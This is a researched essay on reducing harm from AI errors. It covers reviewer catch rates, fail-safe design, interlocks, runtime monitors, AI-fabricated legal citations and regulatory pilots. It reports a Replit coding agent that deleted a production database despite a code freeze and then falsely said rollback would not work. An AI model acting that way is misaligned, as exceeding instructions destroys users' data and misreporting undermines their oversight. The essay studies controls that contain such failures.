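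People may have less trouble with omissions than machines do. *For the record* concludes from simulation studies that clinicians may find omissions particularly hard to spot, but Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. Detection probably depends largely on whether the reviewer knows what should be there. The clinician who wrote the hospital's note would expect two orders, while a pharmacist would have to look up what to expect.

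### Do people and AI do better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. According to MIT Sloan's summary, combinations did best on tasks where people outperformed the AI and on tasks that involved creating content.

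Reviewers who are better at the task than the AI can usually tell when to overrule it, but those who are worse will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians, half of them with access to a language model, diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, yet the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. These physicians apparently made too little use of good advice, whereas the Pakistani physicians accepted too much bad advice.

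All of these experiments used AI weaker than today's models. If anything, the improvement since then makes the finding more relevant, because AI now outperforms its reviewers on more tasks.

But these studies measured average performance. A pharmacist may lower the average by querying many correct orders and still stop the one that would kill a patient. Whether she can introduce errors of her own matters more than the average. Suppose the model writes 1,000 safe orders and one dangerous order a day, and she catches 70% of the dangerous ones. If she also changes 1 in 1,000 safe orders into dangerous ones, patients will receive an average of 1.3 dangerous orders a day, more than without any review. The hospital can prevent this by letting her block an order but not rewrite it. A blocked order then goes back to the clinician, and the delay is safe for most patients.

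### Judging before seeing the output

Reviewers rely less on a machine if they make up their own minds first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites experiments in which asking people to decide before they saw an AI recommendation reduced over-reliance. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* reports a similar pattern in medical imaging, where readers depended more on a computer's marks when they saw them from the start than when they saw them after making a first judgement.

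In the hospital, a pharmacist could read the clinician's note and enter the drug and dose herself before seeing the software's order. A program would then compare the two. Because she wouldn't have to spot errors, the low-prevalence effect would matter much less. She could still misread the note the same way the model did, and she would be doing much of the work the hospital hoped to save. The hospital might therefore reserve this design for the most dangerous drugs.

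### Two reviewers

If each of two pharmacists misses 30% of dangerous orders, and they miss them independently, 9% will get past both. Reaching the limit of 1 in 3,650 this way would take seven pharmacists per order. In practice it would take more, because the same cases are hard for every reviewer and the rarity of errors affects them all alike.

The rule for combining reviewers' judgements also matters. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which pooling more judgements from data labellers reduced misses in nearly every condition. The exception was a condition in which only 10% of the cases were targets and individuals missed more than half of them. Voting among models has the same problem. If each of three reviewers independently misses 55% of the errors, a majority will miss 57%. If a single objection is enough to stop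 the order, only the 17% of errors that all three miss will get through. The hospital should use the second rule and accept the extra false alarms.

The reviewers also need to work separately. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. In one of them, two people searched together, which didn't increase the detection of rare targets.

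### Warnings, explanations and links to sources

Reviewers can concentrate on the cases most likely to be wrong if something identifies them. In June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reported a trial in which 72 physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, plus a traffic-light signal for each case based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two aids together, so it's unclear which one helped.

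Such a warning fails when all the models make the same error, because the light will then be green. *The message matters* explains that older detection software for mammograms helps readers catch the cancers it marks, but makes them more likely to miss the cancers it doesn't mark than if they had no software. Reviewers may therefore be more likely to miss an error when the light is green than when there is no light.

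Explanations can help reviewers catch errors, but a fluent argument can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had received a misleading answer did no better after seeing the model's reasoning.

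Links from each claim to its source are more likely to help, because they make checking easier without giving reasons to accept the answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, says that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. The hospital's software could show each field of the order beside the words in the note that it came from. A pharmacist would then see "150 mg" next to "250 mg". A link to a 60-page judgment would help a lawyer much less than a link to the relevant paragraph. The evidence for this design is indirect, because these studies tested explanations, not links. Links also don't help reviewers find omissions unless the software marks the parts of the source that it didn't use.

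Software can do some of the checking, but reviewers then have to deal with its mistakes. Liu and colleagues tested citation checkers on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. The best result came from GPT-5, which still missed about one error in six (84.4% recall). Its F1 score of 55.0% implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. A lawyer who finds that most warnings are false may start to ignore them.

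### Planted errors

Planting known errors among real cases is the most direct way to measure a catch rate. If the hospital plants 100 dangerous orders and its pharmacists stop 90, the true catch rate is probably between 82% and 95%. If the pharmacists miss a planted order, the software has to withdraw it before it reaches a patient.

Planted errors have to be rare, or reviewers will get used to finding errors and catch more of them than they normally would. At one planted order per 100 real ones, the 11,000 that the safety case calls for would take three years, and errors would still be about 11 times as common as usual. At one per ten, the test would take less than four months, but the pharmacists would see far more errors than they do in their normal work.

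Planting errors might also improve performance by keeping errors from becoming rare, but the evidence is weak. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols: Inserting Catch Trials Does Not Improve Sensitivity over Double Screening* found that planting had no advantage over having two readers. The series that tried pairs of searchers tested seven remedies, and the only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned immediately whether they were right. The improvement carried over to the ordinary periods between bursts, when people received no feedback, but false alarms also increased.

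The timing of feedback seems to matter. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every case makes the low-prevalence effect larger, probably because it mostly confirms that nothing was wrong. The hospital could therefore begin each shift with a short practice batch full of errors, with immediate feedback, and wait until later to report on the orders planted during the rest of the day. Raka and colleagues propose similar exercises for medical trainees, who would also estimate how many errors they had caught and compare that with the real number.

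### Limits on volume

Checking each of the 1,000 daily orders for one minute takes nearly 17 hours, so the hospital needs more than two pharmacists. A cap on orders per pharmacist would make a proper check possible, but it may not do much about people's tendency to miss errors when errors are rare. Forcing people to respond more slowly was another of the seven remedies that failed, and Caruso and colleagues found no clear link between time limits and the size of this effect.

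Choosing which orders to review helps more. In the earlier example, the 100 uncommon and strange orders contained 95% of the dangerous errors. If the pharmacists review only those, they have ten times as long for each, and about 1 in 105 is dangerous instead of 1 in 1,000. The other 900 orders would go out with only mechanical checks and would contain about 183 dangerous errors in ten years, so selective review can be only one part of the design.

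### When human review works

The strongest reason to keep a human reviewer is that nobody can write down everything that makes an output acceptable. A pharmacist may notice that the hospital is sending tablets to a patient who can't swallow, even though no rule mentions swallowing. In Bedi and colleagues' study, clinicians found omissions that the software had not marked, and these made up 22.3% of the total. People can also recognise when a rule is wrong, which a mechanical check can't do.

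Reviewers do catch many errors under favourable conditions, as they did in the speech-recognition notes from the start of this section. Errors in those notes were so common that every editor expected to find some. The software was also much cruder than today's, so its mistakes were probably easier to see. The conference reviewers, by contrast, had to find a flaw in a long argument that looked finished, and may not have expected one.

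A hospital can reasonably rely on a pharmacist's review if she is at least as competent at the task as the model, has the note and the patient's record in front of her, and can check each field quickly. She also needs enough time, permission to block an order without justifying the delay, and regular exposure to errors so that she keeps expecting them. A law that requires human oversight can put a person in the reviewer's role, but it doesn't ensure any of these conditions.

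Even then, the hospital should use its measured catch rate in its safety case. If pharmacists stop 90% of dangerous orders, review reduces the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the remaining safeguards have to reduce it by another factor of 365.

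## How can harm be limited when a wrong output gets through?

If the hospital's model writes one dangerous order a day and the pharmacists stop 90% of them, about 36 a year still get past review. Designers can reduce the harm from those orders by making them slow to take effect, easy to reverse or too small to be fatal. Their options depend on whether the task has a safe state to fall back to.

### Stopping a payment and stopping an aircraft

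A bank can hold a suspicious payment. The money stays in the account, and a mistaken hold usually only delays the payment. The bank's software can therefore be fail-safe, so that any fault, timeout or doubt leads to a hold. An aircraft in flight keeps moving when its control software stops, so it has to be fail-operational, with a backup ready to take over at once.

| Task | What happens if the software stops | What the design needs |
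|---|---|---|
| Supplier payment | The money stays where it is | A reliable way to stop |
| Flight control | The aircraft flies on uncontrolled | A second controller, already running |
| Repeat prescription | A clinician writes the order later | A reliable way to stop |
| Emergency order | The patient may die waiting | A fast substitute for the software |

In a fail-safe design, even a crude alarm is useful, because a false alarm only causes a delay. A fail-operational design needs a second way of doing the whole job, which usually costs far more. Designers should therefore look hard for a safe state before deciding that there isn't one, since even an aircraft can stay safely on the ground before takeoff.

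A system can also leave a safe state partway through a task. If software stops after taking money from one account but before adding it to another, the money is missing from both. Databases avoid this by grouping such steps into a transaction, which either completes or leaves everything as it was.

### Limits on a payment agent

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. Its engineers can limit the damage from a wrong payment in several ways without improving the model.

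Designers can make the system refuse any action that isn't explicitly allowed. A payment system, for example, could pay only approved suppliers whose invoices match a purchase order. If it instead blocked only the payments on a forbidden list, it would let through any harmful payment that the list's writers hadn't anticipated.

Designers can let an agent propose actions without letting it carry them out. For example, the agent writes a payment request, and a separate program, which alone has the bank password, decides whether to make the payment. This program can also enforce the other limits, much as the checkpoint did in the abstention experiment.

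Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task needs. This agent needs to read invoices and write requests. If it could also edit the list of approved suppliers, it could add a fraudster and then pay him.

A company can limit the losses from a faulty payment agent by capping the size of each payment and the daily total. A cap of $5,000 per payment is not enough on its own, because the agent could make a thousand payments. With a daily cap, the loss can't exceed the cap multiplied by the number of days before someone notices the fault. At $50,000 a day, that is $350,000 if the company checks its accounts weekly and $50,000 if it checks them daily.

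A delay gives people time to cancel a payment before it becomes final. If they discover half of the remaining wrong payments each day, a one-day hold lets them cancel 50% of the total and a three-day hold lets them cancel 87.5%. But a three-day hold doesn't help if the company learns of an error only when an unpaid supplier complains a month later.

Caps also work when the unpredictable part of a system is a person. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery by pressing a button. Nobody can verify what a patient in pain will do, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. If, for example, each press delivers 1 mg and the pump then does not respond to the button for ten minutes, the patient can get only about 6 mg an hour, however often she presses.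 The drawback is that the cap also applies to a patient who needs more.

### An instruction and an enforced limit

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, despite instructions not to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing the agent and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may alter the live system.

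According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. These warnings were part of the model's input, so they could make a delete command less likely, but they couldn't block one because the agent had direct access to the live data. SaaStr had not realised that its app used a single database for both testing and real customers. If the agent's account had lacked permission to delete, the database would have refused the command.

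The agent also generated a false message that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data anyway. Companies therefore need a way to check their backups without relying on the agent. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" deserves the same caution, because it is generated text and not a record of what caused the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced automatic separation of development and production (live) databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which users can talk to the agent without risking their code. He wrote in a post quoted by The Stack that separating the databases would prevent such deletions "categorically". SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

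*Development and production databases*, in Replit's current documentation, explains that the agent can now read production data through a read-only copy but can't change it directly. The agent can still delete a column from the development database, and that deletion reaches the production database when the user publishes the app. Before that happens, Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial on a copy and waits for the user's approval, which relies on the user reading the warning carefully.

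Replit also provides ways to undo mistakes. Users can recover a deleted production database by contacting the company within seven days. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes automatic snapshots that include the project's files, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases.

### What happened when software replaced the interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, built by the Canadian company AECL. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses the machine gave between June 1985 and January 1987.

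The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times as strong, because a filter absorbed much of the energy. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the filter, it could kill the patient.

An interlock prevents an action unless a condition holds. For example, a microwave oven won't run with its door open. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent protective circuits. AECL decided not to duplicate all of these in the next model, the Therac-25, and relied on software for many of the same checks.

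In March 1986, a radiation therapy operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed her mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electron. The treatment machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and its software could miss a change made during that time. The screen showed that the beam was ready, but when she started the treatment, the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which her manual did not explain.

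The display wrongly showed that the patient had received far too little radiation, because the overdose had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator pressed a key to continue, and the machine fired again. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations suggested the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. The same fault injured a second patient in Tyler that April, and he died within three weeks.

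The Therac-20 contained the same software error as the Therac-25. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers sometimes tripped three times a week when new students learning to use it edited their entries in unusual ways. The protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. The two machines differed in other respects, but this is unusually direct evidence that an independent interlock can keep a software error from causing harm.

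Before the Tyler accidents, a consultant and Canada's radiation regulator had both urged AECL to add an independent device to verify the turntable's position. The consultant recommended it after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, and the regulator requested it that November. AECL instead modified the existing switches and the software, then claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited that claim to explain why they hadn't suspected the machine when a patient developed burns.

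The Therac-25 stopped itself when it detected a fault, but operators had learned to restart it. One clinic sometimes saw 40 dose-rate faults in a day, and operators could resume treatment up to five times, each time with a single keystroke. The Canadian regulator wanted such faults to end the treatment, but the manufacturer, AECL, only reduced the number of restarts from five to three.

A different software error from the one behind the Tyler deaths caused another overdose in Yakima in January 1987, so correcting the first error did not make the machine safe. The eventual repairs included a hardware circuit that shut off the beam after one pulse at an unsafe level, whatever the cause. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety should never depend on software alone, because there is always another bug.

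The hospital could add a similar physical limit for its most dangerous drugs. If a dispensing cabinet releases only one small vial at a time, a nurse can't draw a tenfold overdose from a single release, even if every program has approved the dose.

### Handing control to a simpler system

When stopping is dangerous, designers can use a runtime monitor instead of an interlock that shuts everything down. The monitor watches the system as it works and hands control to a simpler, trusted system before harm occurs. The best-known design of this kind is the simplex architecture.

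Sha illustrates the idea with two programs that sort a list, a fast one that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that is proved correct. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any, then checks that the list is in order. If the fast program takes too long or gets the order wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, even if someone replaces the fast program with a much worse one.

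A steering command is harder to check, because there may be no single right answer. The monitor therefore checks whether the command would leave the system in what engineers call a "recoverable state", one from which the simple controller could still keep it safe. If it would, the command goes ahead, even if it is a poor one.

The Boeing 777 uses a version of this idea. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses simpler rules developed for the Boeing 747, which by 2008 had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary one can handle.

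The monitor must hand over control while the simple controller can still prevent the accident. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can no longer brake in time.

A car travelling at speed v and braking with deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/(2a). At 100 miles per hour, or 44.7 metres per second, and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, that is about 125 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car travels 4.5 metres between checks, so the monitor has to apply the brakes when the wall is still about 130 metres away. More generally, engineers can shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin based on how fast the system can change and how long the monitor waits between checks, as *A Distributed Simplex Architecture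 for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes.

Switching too early is also a problem, because the better controller is then used less. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, reduce this problem by calculating in advance the states from which each of several fallback controllers can recover, then choosing among them as conditions change. They tested the method on a physical robot steered by a machine-learning controller. The monitor's decisions took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is under a tenth of the time between commands.

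Monitors of this kind already save lives. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, a system called Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, says on its page *Auto GCAS* that the system has saved 13 pilots in 12 incidents.

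Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when they change the main controller, which would be a great advantage with language models because they change often. But the monitor needs a way to predict harm, and Samani and Atkeson note that a filter blocks only the violations its model can predict. Engineers can use physics to predict where a car will stop, but they have no comparable equation for how close a legal brief is to causing a wrongful conviction.

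The hospital can still use the same reasoning to set deadlines. Suppose a patient needs a drug within five minutes and a clinician needs two minutes to write the order by hand. The software must hand over to the clinician after three minutes at the latest, and sooner if the clinician might be busy. For common emergencies, the hospital could also keep standard orders that its pharmacists have approved in advance, so that staff don't need the software.

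### Automated repairs to a cloud network

There is some evidence from cloud computing that these limits work with AI agents. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), a June paper from Microsoft's Azure networking division, describes agents that diagnose and repair faults in a large network.

Before an agent changes a device, the system saves the device's settings and checks that the rest of the network could keep working if the device failed. It blocks any action that could affect too many devices or customers and passes the case to an engineer. It also limits how often agents may act and how many devices they may change at once. After each repair, the system tests the result and restores the old settings if the test fails.

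Agents start by suggesting repairs for people to carry out, and gradually earn more freedom. If they fail too often on one kind of fault, a "circuit breaker" automatically reduces their authority for that kind. If failures rise everywhere, the whole system can return to only suggesting repairs.

Malik reports that the agents resolved over 90% of well-understood faults without human help. They made unnecessary repairs in less than 5% of cases, and none of these affected customers. An error rate near 5% would be disastrous for medication orders, but a network can tolerate it because it has spare devices and can restore most settings within moments.

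These are the operator's own results. The paper reports no critical incidents, but Malik doesn't give the number of repairs, so the result can't be turned into a limit on the incident rate. By the rule of three, having no incidents would put the rate below 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 repairs and below 1 in a million after 3 million, with 95% confidence. The paper also doesn't test each safeguard separately, so it can't show which ones prevented harm.

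### Harm that nobody can undo

Rollback restores records, but it can't reverse what people have already done because of them. If an agent emails a patient's file to the wrong person, deleting the sent message doesn't undo the disclosure. Cancelling a drug order doesn't undo a dose the nurse has already given. Safeguards for such actions have to work before the irreversible step. A hospital could let its software cancel an order at any time, for example, but require a separate check at the bedside before a nurse gives a dangerous drug.

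Rollback can also destroy good data. If at noon the hospital restores last night's copy of its database, it may lose about 500 correct orders along with the wrong one. Some patients will already have received the drugs in those orders, and without a record of this, staff might give them a second dose. Reversing only the faulty change is safer, but the hospital needs a log of every change and of anything that depended on it.

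A fallback can fail too. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the simplex architecture guarantees safety only if the monitor and the simple controller both keep running. A crash in their operating system can disable them. Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple one. For the same reason, the hospital shouldn't keep its backup order forms on the server that runs the AI.

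A rarely used fallback may have been broken for months before anyone needs it. If it breaks at random, at a low rate of λ times a year, and staff test it every T years, a break stays hidden for T/2 years on average. The chance that the fallback is broken when needed is therefore about λT/2. For a fallback that breaks on average once in ten years, this is 5% with yearly tests and about 0.4% with monthly ones.

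Clinicians who have stopped writing orders may also be slow and out of practice on the day the software fails, when all 1,000 orders come back to them. Samani and Atkeson recommend sending some cases to every alternative source even when the model is performing well, so that the evidence about each stays current. The hospital could have clinicians write 20 randomly chosen orders a day without the software. That would keep them in practice and provide about 7,300 orders a year for measuring their error rate. If none of those orders is dangerous, that is enough to show that the rate is below about 1 in 2,400.

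## What do courts, medicine and aviation require?

The hospital has set its own limit on dangerous orders, but outside authorities also decide what its software may do and who is responsible when it harms someone. Courts mostly punish errors after someone has filed them. Medical regulators have begun to allow supervised pilot programs, and aviation regulators approve software before it is used in flight.

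### Fabricated citations in court

In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline. The lawyers had used ChatGPT for legal research, and their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge punished them for this as well as for the original mistake.

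These details come from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that the French lawyer Damien Charlotin started in 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The database held 99 cases in May 2025 (Hiltzik, 2025, *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession*) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

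The true number is certainly higher. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026), a post on a law professors' blog, explains that many fakes go unnoticed, courts don't always mention the ones they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to search.

Fabricated citations can end up in a judge's order, as they did in a Georgia murder case. Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence, had asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to draft the state's briefs and a proposed order for the judge to sign, and did not check the citations. According to the Georgia Supreme Court's *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), the judge's order denying the request contained nine citations to cases that either did not exist or did not support the point. Leslie later identified 12 more bad citations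 in her briefs to the trial court.

The judge signed the order with the false citations in it, and Payne's lawyer told the justices that he hadn't noticed them either, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026). Three lawyers, two of whom had good reason to doubt the text, had handled it before the Georgia Supreme Court caught the false citations.

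In May 2026, the Georgia Supreme Court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months and ordered 12 extra hours of legal education. It also cancelled the trial judge's order and told the judge to write a new one without help from either side. Cancelling the order corrected the record, but Payne is still harmed because she has to wait in prison for the new ruling. Her lawyer said the delay could last months or years.

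### Who answers for a false citation

The person who signs a filing is responsible for it, whatever tool produced the text. The Georgia court has no rule against responsible use of AI, and it relied on an existing rule that lawyers must check their filings. The justices disagreed only about whether to admonish the district attorney's office as well. The majority did so, but two justices objected because the head of the office had apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised new policies.

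Some courts now explicitly require filers to check their citations. In July 2026, a Georgia trial judge issued Fulton County Superior Court's *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2026), which covers briefs and proposed orders, including those filed by people without a lawyer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes a court rule that makes filers verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately. A signed promise to check is useful mainly because filers can't later say they didn't know they had to.

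### Why sanctions have not ended the practice

People without a lawyer filed the false citations in 60% of the US cases that the company LawDistrict analysed, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts* (2026). Judges have generally treated these people leniently, and someone who goes to court only once is unlikely to have read about earlier fines.

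Penalties for lawyers who file false citations are small and uneven. Similar errors have led to anything from a warning to a suspension. LawDistrict counted more than $1.15 million in fines and other monetary sanctions, or about $1,000 for each of the roughly 1,100 US cases then in the database. Suppose a lawyer saves $200 worth of time per brief by not checking citations. A $1,000 fine outweighs that saving only if courts fine her for more than one brief in five. Damage to her reputation may worry her more, but Charlotin points out that lawyers with false citations sometimes still win because they were right on the merits.

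Deterrence also depends on people knowing they are taking a risk. In a Louisiana case, a law clerk had found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations and fined him $1,000, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A larger fine might not have changed his behaviour, because he believed the corrected draft was accurate.

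The number of cases has started to fall. Charlotin has logged 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. Part of this fall may disappear as he finds more cases. His database grew by about 880 cases between mid-May and late November, but based on the quarterly figures, only about 700 cases date from those months, so he must also have added older ones.

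Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, supports this explanation by reporting that the newest models almost never cite academic sources that don't exist. Three years of sanctions came before the decline, but the figures don't separate their effect from that of the technology.

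Models that invent fewer cases may still make as many errors. In LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors, 53% were fabricated citations, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Misrepresented cases are harder to catch than invented ones, so if better models misrepresent real cases instead of inventing them, courts will catch a smaller share of the errors.

### Errors in clinical notes and the FDA

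Even a low rate of hallucinated sentences can affect many AI-written clinical notes. At the earlier figure of 1.47% of sentences, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination if errors were independent. Many would be harmless, and clustering would lower the share of affected notes, but a clinician who signs 20 notes a day should still expect several to contain errors.

In the United States, the clinician who signs a note drafted by an AI scribe usually makes the final decision on its contents. Many AI scribes reach hospitals without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. In 2016, Congress excluded much administrative and record-keeping software from the definition of a medical device. This exclusion depends more on the software's stated purpose than on its risk, since an allergy missing from a note can do as much harm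 as one missing from a device's output.

In 1976, the FDA gained the power to approve medical devices before they are sold, after a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield had caused serious infections. Software that diagnoses patients or chooses their treatment can count as a device. One condition for exempting decision-support software from review is that a health professional can independently examine the reasons for its recommendations. Software that sends a hospital's orders straight to a patient could not meet this condition, because no professional would be there to examine the reasons.

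Generative models fit this system awkwardly because they can answer questions that their makers never tested. When the FDA held an advisory meeting on generative AI in November 2024, it had authorised hundreds of devices that use AI but none built on a large language model. It has made one concession to software that changes often, which is to let a manufacturer submit a plan for future changes along with the device and then make those changes without a new application. This suits planned retraining with fixed tests better than a switch to a vendor's latest general-purpose model.

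### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has suspended some of its own rules for a trial. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions. It may renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed professional has already prescribed them. It may not change a treatment or handle controlled drugs, and Doctronic also excluded injections.

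A shortage of doctors prompted the pilot. All but five of Utah's counties lack enough primary care doctors in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking a drug they need, so abstention is not perfectly safe for this task.

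In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewal, doctors review less of the AI's work at each stage. They review the first 250 patients' renewals before these go out and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* puts the first threshold at 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases, followed by random sampling.

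On any of these accounts, the thresholds are too low to rule out rare errors. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a dangerous error would show only that the error rate is probably below 1 in 83, and 1,250 that it is probably below about 1 in 417. Checking a 10% sample afterwards would find only a tenth of the dangerous renewals, and the patients might have taken the drugs by then.

The first five months of results, published in May, come from the phase in which doctors review everything. Per 100 requests, the results are roughly as follows.

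| What the AI did | Requests | What doctors concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 72 | The first doctor agreed with 65 or 66, and a second doctor accepted 4 more |
| Passed the case to a doctor | 28 | Doctors agreed with about 19 and considered 9 too cautious |

Doctronic can report that at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. But a second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. A second doctor might have objected to some of the renewals that the first approved.

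The doctors also worked for Doctronic and judged each request on information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the doctor might not have known it was missing. The sample was small, and the results measure agreement, not harm to patients. Utah has begun an independent evaluation. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging for ordinary cases, but reviewers who often disagree with each other can't reliably measure rare errors.

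One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals because some refusals were too cautious. If it does, Utah should restart the count, as it should after any change to the model.

About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. Seven months in, doctors were still reviewing every renewal.

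### Who answers for a bad renewal

Under the agreement, Doctronic is fully responsible for monitoring and running its system, and injured patients can still sue. The company also has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But each renewal carries a clinician's name, and the state has promised not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber if the clinician had no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to someone who made no decision, but it means that the licensing authority, where patients usually take complaints, has nobody to discipline for the decision itself.

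TechTarget reports that the health-law professor Michelle Mello has criticised the lack of clarity about who is accountable for injuries. Utah later said it had updated the pilot's terms to clarify liability.

Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension, arguing that patients who keep renewing drugs without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's head said its members had learned of the programme from the news. Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, which addresses the concern about the first phase but not about later phases. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, and that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

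Federal law also doesn't allow an AI program to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah went further in October 2026, when an app from Nolla Health began prescribing eight acne creams and gels without a doctor writing the prescription. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 patients weekly, then checks at least 10% each month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

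Utah handled this pilot better, because Nolla met the licensing board before the launch and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews. The likely side effects are also mild, such as redness and peeling, so a 500-patient trial is more reasonable for acne cream than for the heart or psychiatric drugs that many people take for years.

### Software that flies

Aviation's rules for software developed alongside the first digital aircraft systems, not in response to any single crash. RTCA, an industry standards body, published DO-178 in 1982, and both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept the current version, DO-178C, as a way to show that software is fit to fly. The standard has five levels, based on how much harm a failure could do. Because testing can't show that software meets aviation's numerical safety targets, the standard concentrates on how engineers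 write and check the software.

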